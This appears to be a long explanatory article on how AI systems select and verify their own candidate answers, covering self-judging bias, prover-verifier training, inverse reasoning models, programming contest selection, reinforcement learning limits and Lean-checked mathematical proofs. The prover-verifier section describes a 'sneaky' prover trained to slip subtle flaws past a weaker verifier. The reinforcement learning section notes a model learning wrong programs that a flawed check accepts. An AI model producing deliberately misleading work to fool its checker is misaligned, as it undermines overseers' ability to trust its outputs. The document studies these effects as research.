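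In the 2026 experiments, the variance kept falling, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The squared bias fell at first and then levelled off. It changed by at most 8% between 10 and 20 rounds, while the variance fell by 19% to 28%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and benchmark. Buvanesh and colleagues extended the curves and estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error with unlimited rounds.

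That last estimate is less informative than it looks. With unlimited rounds, every average rating settles on a fixed value, so every pair that isn't tied has p equal to 0 or 1, where the variance is zero. Bias would then account for nearly all of the remaining error even if the verifier were excellent. The amount of remaining error matters more. When Qwen3.5-4B judged its own solutions with SCORPIO, it still misranked 17% of pairs on HMMT and 23% on LiveCodeBench after 20 rounds.

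The design of the comparisons affects bias and variance differently. Judging candidates in groups of four produced less bias than judging them singly, but groups of eight produced more bias than smaller groups on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because eight programs are too many to examine at once. V1's tournament had more variance than random pairing but less bias on LiveCodeBench. Closely matched candidates are harder to judge consistently, though they seem to prompt a more careful comparison.

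Ranking error, like AUROC, averages over all pairs, so it is a poor measure of the verifier's accuracy on the few highest-scoring samples, which determine the best-of-N result when the pool is large.

### Would a larger model or a different judge help?

Both models in the main test are small by current standards, so Buvanesh and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that an AI system carries out by typing commands into a computer. The model attempted each task eight times and rated summaries of its attempts in groups of four. Selection accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage, and again the variance kept falling while the bias did not.

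This result shows that the problem isn't confined to small models, but it comes from one model on one benchmark. The verifier also saw summaries instead of the full attempts, so some of the errors it missed may not have appeared in what it was given. With eight samples, GPT-OSS-20B and V1 had gaps of about 5 points on LiveCodeBench and 6 on HMMT. The tasks are too different to tell whether the stronger model is more or less accurate at checking its own work.

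Changing the judge helped more than adding rounds. The researchers kept Qwen3.5-4B's solutions and had GPT-OSS-20B rate them, again for 20 rounds.

| | HMMT, own judge | HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench, own judge | LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking error | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Selection accuracy | 67.6% | 75.0% | 57.0% | 71.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B is more capable than the generator, so its better performance as a judge doesn't show that a judge is better merely because it didn't write the solutions. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the generator's own family, also outperformed the generator as a judge. Anyone who can run a stronger model as a judge can also have it solve the problems.

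Zhao and colleagues had tried the opposite arrangement, with the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash checking Gemini 1.5 Pro's solutions. This pairing solved 7 of the 15 AIME questions, compared with 8 when Pro checked its own work and 4 with voting. But on MATH500 it solved 456 problems, fewer than voting did. A weak verifier can be good value on hard problems, where voting does poorly, but no help on easier ones.

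Combining several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, had about the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B on the LiveCodeBench solutions. The two models disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Gemma alone was right on 7.7% of all pairs and Qwen alone on 6.2%. Since Qwen misranked about 23% of pairs, both models must have been wrong on about 15%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only about 5%.

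Even a perfect rule for deciding which of the two judges to trust would therefore leave about two-thirds of Qwen's errors uncorrected. A third model might share fewer of the errors, but these two judges already shared most of theirs despite coming from different companies. He et al. found the same difficulty with model-written tests.

### Solve again or check again?

Checking can cost far more than solving. Each check in Zhao and colleagues' AIME test produced about 13,000 tokens, so 50 checks on each of 200 solutions came to 130 million tokens, or about $650 per question at the prices of the time. The solutions were limited to 8,192 tokens each, so writing all 200 cost at most about $8. Discarding poor candidates after ten checks lowered the total to about $200, and using Flash for the checks lowered it to $12.

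Using the extra computation to generate more samples and take a vote would not have helped. A vote among 1,000 solutions got 3 of the AIME questions right, one fewer than a vote among 200. The largest gains came from increasing the number of solutions and the number of checks together.

A hypothetical example shows why a system needs to balance solving and checking. A generator solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. A check accepts 80% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, and repeated checks of the same candidate are independent. Each attempt or check uses one call, and the system can make 200 calls in total. It returns the candidate that passes the most checks.

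| Checks per candidate | Candidates | Coverage | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 98% | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 87% | 8% |
| 4 | 40 | 55% | 40% |
| 9 | 20 | 33% | 32% |
| 19 | 10 | 18% | 18% |

With few checks per candidate, the system usually has a correct candidate but can't identify it. More checks make identification more reliable but leave less of the budget for generating candidates, so with many checks there is seldom a correct one to find. The best allocation in the table uses four-fifths of the budget for checking.

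Repeating a check does not correct mistakes that the verifier makes every time. Without such mistakes, unlimited checks on 40 candidates would raise accuracy from 40% to the full coverage of 55%. If the verifier always accepts one in 50 of the wrong candidates, accuracy is 25% with either four checks or unlimited checks, because those wrong candidates score higher than the correct ones however often the system repeats the check.

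The real experiments with V1 show a similar limit. When the pool grew from 8 to 128 candidates, GPT-OSS-20B's selection accuracy improved only modestly. The gap between accuracy and coverage widened from about 5 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench and from about 6 to 11 on HMMT, even though checking had continued until accuracy stopped rising.

A system can also use computation to merge candidates instead of choosing between them. Recursive Self-Aggregation, a 2025 method from Venkatraman and colleagues, gives the model random subsets of its solutions, asks it to write an improved solution from each subset, and repeats the process with the new solutions. On LiveCodeBench, starting with 128 solutions instead of 8 took about 16 times as much computation and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's final accuracy by 6 points.

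On one task, the cause was a mistake that spread. The model was supposed to write a complete program, but 5.8% of its first attempts tried to call an external tool, which the test did not allow. The model copied this mistake in later attempts, and after ten rounds 40% of the pool contained such calls. When Buvanesh and colleagues used SCORPIO to discard the lower-scoring half after each round, the calls almost disappeared and accuracy on that task rose from 40% to 87%. With this filter, larger pools also improved accuracy across the benchmark.

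Checking unfinished solutions can reduce the computation spent on completing them. In another test by the same researchers, the system rated partial solutions every 2,048 tokens and dropped the worst quarter. Rating them three times instead of once improved final accuracy by 2 to 6 points. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B scored 10 points higher with this method than with the stronger of two earlier methods, one of which relied on a trained process reward model. The researchers think the reward model did poorly because its training data was mathematical. Accuracy remained below coverage in this test too.

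### Working backwards from the answer

A verifier can also improve by using a different kind of evidence. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a model to write the reasoning that leads from a given problem to a given answer. To judge a candidate, this inverse model reads the problem and the candidate's answer, then calculates the probability it assigns to the candidate's reasoning, averaged over the tokens. Scoring generates no text, so it takes only one pass through the model per candidate.

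Training on correct solutions alone didn't work well because the inverse model tended to ignore the answer. Korman therefore added a second objective that penalised the inverse model unless the probability it assigned to the reasoning behind correct answers exceeded the probability it assigned to the reasoning behind wrong ones by a set margin. The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and the inverse model was a fine-tuned copy of it.

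One of the two tasks was Countdown, where the model must reach a target number using arithmetic on four given numbers. The table shows how often each method selected a correct answer from 32 samples. It includes only problems with both correct and wrong samples, since every method would score the same on the others.

| | Problems | Random choice | Majority voting | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
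| Countdown, all | 3,483 | 56.1% | 75.3% | 96.9% |
| Countdown, most samples wrong | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, all | 472 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K, most samples wrong | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |

On Countdown, the selection error fell from 24.7% with voting to 3.1% with the inverse model. A system that stopped at the first candidate above a set score reached 96.2% with an average of only about four samples. On GSM8K, the overall difference between the inverse model and voting is within the margin of error. The inverse model did better than voting when most samples were wrong and worse when most were right. When most were right, it chose correctly on 92.7% of problems, compared with 99.7% for voting.

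Countdown is an unusually favourable task. Korman points out that its answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which reveals much of the solution, while the answer to a GSM8K problem is a single number. Far fewer lines of reasoning end in (8 − 2) × (5 − 3) than in 12. More importantly, a few lines of ordinary code can check a Countdown answer exactly by doing the arithmetic and comparing the result with the target, which would reduce the 3.1% error to zero. The GSM8K result is the better guide to problems that lack such a check. On GSM8K, the method has an advantage only on questions that the generator usually gets wrong, and even on those the inverse model failed more than 60% of the time.

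### Training solutions to be easier to check

A developer can also keep the verifier's computation fixed and train the generator to write solutions that are easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. The idea is still in use.

The training has two players. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, in the main experiment with about a thousandth of the prover's computation in its initial training, scores them. Each round has two phases:

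1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to get high scores from that verifier in two roles. In the "helpful" role it must write correct solutions, and in the "sneaky" role it must write wrong ones.

The next verifier must learn to catch the mistakes in the sneaky solutions, which serve much the same purpose as the convincing wrong answers Lightman and colleagues collected for their labellers. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects any wrong solution a similar model could write.

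Early sneaky solutions were often absurd. One answered a question about unsold lemonade by discussing the meaning of the word. Later ones contained a single small flaw. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, a gallon covers 400 square feet, and paint comes in whole gallons. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875 and therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, but every later step is correct.

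Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and better at selecting correct solutions. Kirchner and colleagues tested selection on pools in which exactly half of the solutions were correct, so the improvement cannot have come from the prover solving more problems. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable, while one as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

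The researchers then tested whether people found the solutions easier to check. They gave 75 participants 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected about 16,000 judgements. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. This prover was the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's summary, participants made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

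With the helpful prover, human judges became faster and more accurate as training went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, and many more of them were correct. A smaller pilot study suggested that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but the researchers warn that its design was flawed because the judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

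The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. A system that generates many candidates would trade accuracy per sample for a more reliable choice among them. The study did not measure whether this trade improves the accuracy of the final answer. Its problems were also easy and had known answers for training.

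Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by using one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) do this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first training a solver only for correctness, then training a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model can check them. To help select correct solutions, the translator must make the flaws in a wrong solution as visible as the merits of a correct one. If it merely makes every solution more convincing, the verifier will accept more wrong candidates.

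## How much of their coverage do current systems deliver?

The strongest models of 2026 still solve many more tasks in five attempts than in one, so a system that returns a single answer leaves part of its coverage unused. Programming contests show how large the unused part can be, because they limit how many programs a contestant may submit. Developers have reduced the unused part mainly by training models to succeed more often on the first attempt. In research mathematics, models now write proofs faster than people can check them, and only some of these proofs come with a version that software can check.

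### Five attempts at a terminal task

Buvanesh and colleagues took results from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the benchmark they used to test Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those results, going from one attempt to five raises coverage by 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but a selector would still have to find the successful attempts.

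Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the single-attempt scores. Adding each model's gain to its score gives its coverage with five attempts. Both totals correspond to a whole number of the benchmark's 66 tasks, as coverage should.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.2% | 57.9% |
| Coverage with five attempts | 71.2% (47 tasks) | 78.8% (52 tasks) |
| Average successes per covered task, out of five | 4.1 | 3.7 |

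The last row assumes that each single-attempt score is an average over five attempts at every task, which fits the published percentages.

The two models score almost the same with one attempt, but Fable 5.1's successes are spread over five more tasks, so a good selector would help it more. A selector that closed half the gap between its single-attempt score and its coverage would bring Fable 5.1 to about 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best single-attempt score on the same leaderboard, at 64.8%. By late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a separate set of test runs, at 67.2%. That is still below either September model's coverage in five attempts.

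Closing half of the gap may be difficult. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among its own attempts, it scored about 9 points below coverage, though this was on an older version of the benchmark and with eight attempts. Repeating a task also requires a fresh copy of the computer for each attempt. A benchmark can easily provide these copies, but someone who asks a model to repair a live server can't let it try five times and then discard four of the results.

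Errors in the tests also affect these figures. According to Terminal-Bench's release notes, version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks by updating instructions, environments or tests, partly because some tests gave inconsistent results. Artificial Analysis also lists a version 4.1, which grades the same 66 tasks with updated tests.

### Fifty submissions per problem

AlphaCode, which Li and colleagues described in 2022, set the pattern for systems that enter programming contests. It generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted ten, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It first discarded programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement. If one program in a hundred passes, a million programs still leave 10,000 candidates for ten submissions.

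Many of the remaining programs do the same thing in different code, so ten random submissions could waste several attempts on one mistake. AlphaCode therefore ran the programs on extra inputs generated by a second model and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each of the largest groups.

OpenAI used a more elaborate version of this method at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Its system, o1-ioi, was the o1 reasoning model with further training on programming. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours for six problems and could make 50 submissions per problem. Each problem has subtasks that earn points separately, and a contestant keeps the best result on each subtask.

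For each subtask, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs and chose among them in four steps:

1. The model wrote code to generate 256 random test inputs, along with validators that checked whether an input obeyed the problem's rules. An input had to pass at least 75% of the validators.
2. The system grouped programs whose outputs matched on every input.
3. It scored each program using a learned scorer, the public tests and any errors on the generated inputs. A group's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from that group.
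4. It submitted programs from the highest-scoring groups, starting with the hardest subtask. After solving a subtask, it discarded programs for broader subtasks if they gave different outputs on the solved part.

OpenAI set the penalties by simulating the submission process on problems from earlier years. It also calculated what the system would have scored with random submissions and with a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem. It later tested o3, a more extensively trained reasoning model, on the same problems. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

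| System | Submissions per problem | How it chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | The four steps above | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Programs that took the most computation to generate | 395.64 |

o1-ioi's generator had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system's score put it in the 49th percentile. Its selection method gained 57 of the roughly 206 points, or 28%, that separated the score from random selection and the score with 10,000 submissions. The gap would be wider for a system that had to return one program, since o1-ioi could make 50 submissions per problem and the official grader's results showed when it had solved a subtask.

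The score of 362.14 may understate coverage. The paper mostly describes 10,000 programs per subtask, but in one place 10,000 per problem. If the per-subtask figure is right, 10,000 submissions per problem would not have been enough to try every program.

Simple checks helped more on Codeforces, a programming contest website, than at the olympiad. In simulated contests, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without selection, 2092 after discarding programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full method. The public tests accounted for 70% of the improvement. The difference from the olympiad fits the results on weak checks, since public tests can reject obviously wrong programs but often can't identify the correct one among the last few plausible candidates.

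### A later model with a simpler rule

OpenAI's o3 scored higher with 50 submissions than o1-ioi did with 10,000. OpenAI generated 1,024 o3 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, without grouping the programs or using a learned scorer.

Part of the checking had moved into each attempt. On problems whose answers are hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust. It ran both programs on small inputs, compared the outputs, and revised the faster program if they differed. OpenAI says o3 learned this strategy during reinforcement learning without anyone programming it in.

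OpenAI concludes that such learned strategies more than replaced the hand-built selection. This is a fair description of the scores, but it doesn't mean that o3 was better at choosing among finished programs. It was a stronger generator, and it had more recent training data than o1-ioi. The comparison also doesn't show how much of o3's own coverage the 50 submissions collected. (The olympiad took place after the cut-off for o3's training data, and OpenAI searched for the problems in that data without finding them.)

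*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system that still uses hand-built selection. It groups programs and submits up to 50 per problem, taking one from each of the top-ranked groups in turn. Within a group, it ranks programs by the length of the reasoning behind them, as a proxy for how likely they are to be correct. OpenAI used a similar rule for o3.

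*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the contest's grader more directly. On the 2025 olympiad, its system generated 40 new programs per round, for up to 50 rounds per subtask. The generator saw the official verdicts on earlier submissions and lessons from other subtasks of the same problem on which it had done well, so it could correct mistakes that the grader had exposed. But the official grader is an oracle verifier with a limit on its use, so results from such a system provide little evidence about tasks where nobody can supply a reliable verdict.

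### Can training collect what selection cannot?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a check during training to make correct attempts more common. In a simplified version, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets how strongly training resists change. If the original model solves a problem with probability p, the ideal trained model solves it with probability

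p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

where w = e^(1/β). Training multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by w. The table shows the effect on five hypothetical problems when w is 100.

| Chance of success before training | Chance of success after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% |

Training raises average single-attempt accuracy on these problems from 12% to 50%. With unlimited samples, coverage is 80% both before and after training, because the model never solves the last problem. The trained model more often succeeds on its first attempt at problems that previously required many samples and an oracle verifier.

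In this ideal version, coverage can't fall on any problem, but real training uses a limited number of attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success, so the problem seldom contributes to training. Successes on easier problems change the same parameters and may make the rare solution even rarer. This may be one reason Yue and colleagues found that an untrained model can overtake a trained one at large N.

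Yue and colleagues also report that the untrained models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Six popular training algorithms performed about equally well, and none came close to making full use of what the untrained model could do. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning. These findings fit the simplified picture, in which training changes how often a model finds a solution but can't create one that the model would never write.

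The replies by Dragoi and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues concerned which successes should count. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead disputes the limit, arguing that training with a curriculum, an ordered progression of problems, can take a model beyond its untrained version.

Practice on easier, related problems could plausibly explain this. It might raise the chance of solving a hard problem from 0.01% to 1%, at which point ordinary batches start to include successes. If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues observed would depend on how developers choose and order the training problems, rather than being a general limit on reinforcement learning.

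The dispute matters less for a system that must return one answer. The trained model's gain is available from a single attempt, whereas the untrained model's higher coverage at large N helps only if a selector can find its rare correct samples. That coverage is most useful where a strong check exists, such as a proof checker.

A trained system still needs a verifier, but during training rather than when it answers. Suppose a check accepts every correct program and 2% of wrong ones, and the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. Only 34% of the attempts that pass the check, and so earn a reward, are correct. Even if the simplified training continued until every attempt passed, accuracy on that problem would be 34%, the same as returning the first program to pass. Worse, the model would have learned to write the wrong programs that the check misses.

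Training lets developers choose problems with known answers or thorough tests, and what the model learns may carry over to problems that have neither. HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 coding projects, provides no public tests that a selector could use. The OpenAI paper reports that o1 still solved 63.92% of the projects on the first attempt, about three percentage points more than an earlier version. That earlier version had beaten GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning, by about ten points.

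### When the answer is a proof

Many research problems ask for a proof, so there is no short final answer to check against a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learns from judgements of whole proofs instead. Its developers trained a verifier to find and explain flaws in a proof, then used it to train the proof generator.

A verifier trained only to give the right score could reject a flawed proof while citing an error that isn't there. The developers therefore added meta-verification, which checks whether the reported problems are real. They also rewarded the generator for checking and repairing its own proofs before it finished. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to judge, so the developers used more computation to check the difficult ones. They used the results as new training labels to improve the verifier without further human labelling.

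The paper reports strong results on competition mathematics and leaves research-level problems as a future goal. The method reduces the need for human work, but it can carry a mistake from one round to the next. If the verifier consistently misses some kind of gap, extra checks will produce confident wrong labels, and the generator will not be penalized for leaving that gap.

Experts were still the main check in February 2026, when OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level mathematics problems of the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that correctness is hard to establish without expert review because each solution is a long argument in a specialised field.

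Other developers pair a readable proof with a formal one. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that produces both, and journals have accepted some of the results. According to Axiom's founding mathematician, the system has sometimes produced a complete, machine-checked proof for an open problem in about 24 hours. The formal proof settles whether the argument is valid, so referees can concentrate on whether the result is worthwhile and well explained.

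In August, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's solutions to ten old problems. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs and that none contained "sorry", the word that marks a skipped step in Lean. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof checker can't detect this, because it tests logic, not originality. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI said each solution had cost less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

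### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, organized into 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

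Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't the model's coverage because a group can include several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some of the published results may also be wrong, and nobody has measured how accurate the selection is.

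Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists many of the results and marks those with Lean proofs. It quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal proof "could have issues". According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate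 because it includes only what OpenAI's own audit had found by then, and not every revision concerned a mathematical error.

Reading the rest will take much longer than writing it did. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician tried to read a paper on a favourite problem and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away as unintelligible. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI chatbot model, called at least one of the major results "a serious hallucination". One verdict from a language model is weak evidence and could be a false negative, so a reader can't settle whether a result is correct just by asking another model.

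Formal proofs help even when almost nobody understands the written proof. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is hard to compute even a slightly better approximation than standard methods give. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he is fairly sure the proof is correct because it comes with a Lean certificate. He adds that almost no human seems to have understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for years and found much of the manuscript unclear.

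### What independent checks have found

The most detailed outside check concerns an earlier result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. The human check took about a month. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper.

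Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs, so the mismatch doesn't refute the result. But the proof checker has not verified the argument in the paper, which could contain an error even if the theorem is true.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI published a Lean proof, and UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group including two of the researchers who first proposed the hypothesis will verify and explain the work. The group has stressed that its participation doesn't certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

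Another of the three is about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory has a rigorous mathematical foundation, which is the first half of another prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists declared itself satisfied with the proof on 10 November. The committee had checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, but it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

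This division of labour lets people accept a proof that they can't follow. The proof checker verifies the steps, so the experts mainly need to check that the definitions and the final statement express the right problem. The committee has published the formalisation, so others can repeat both checks, but OpenAI had not released the written proof when the committee announced its decision.
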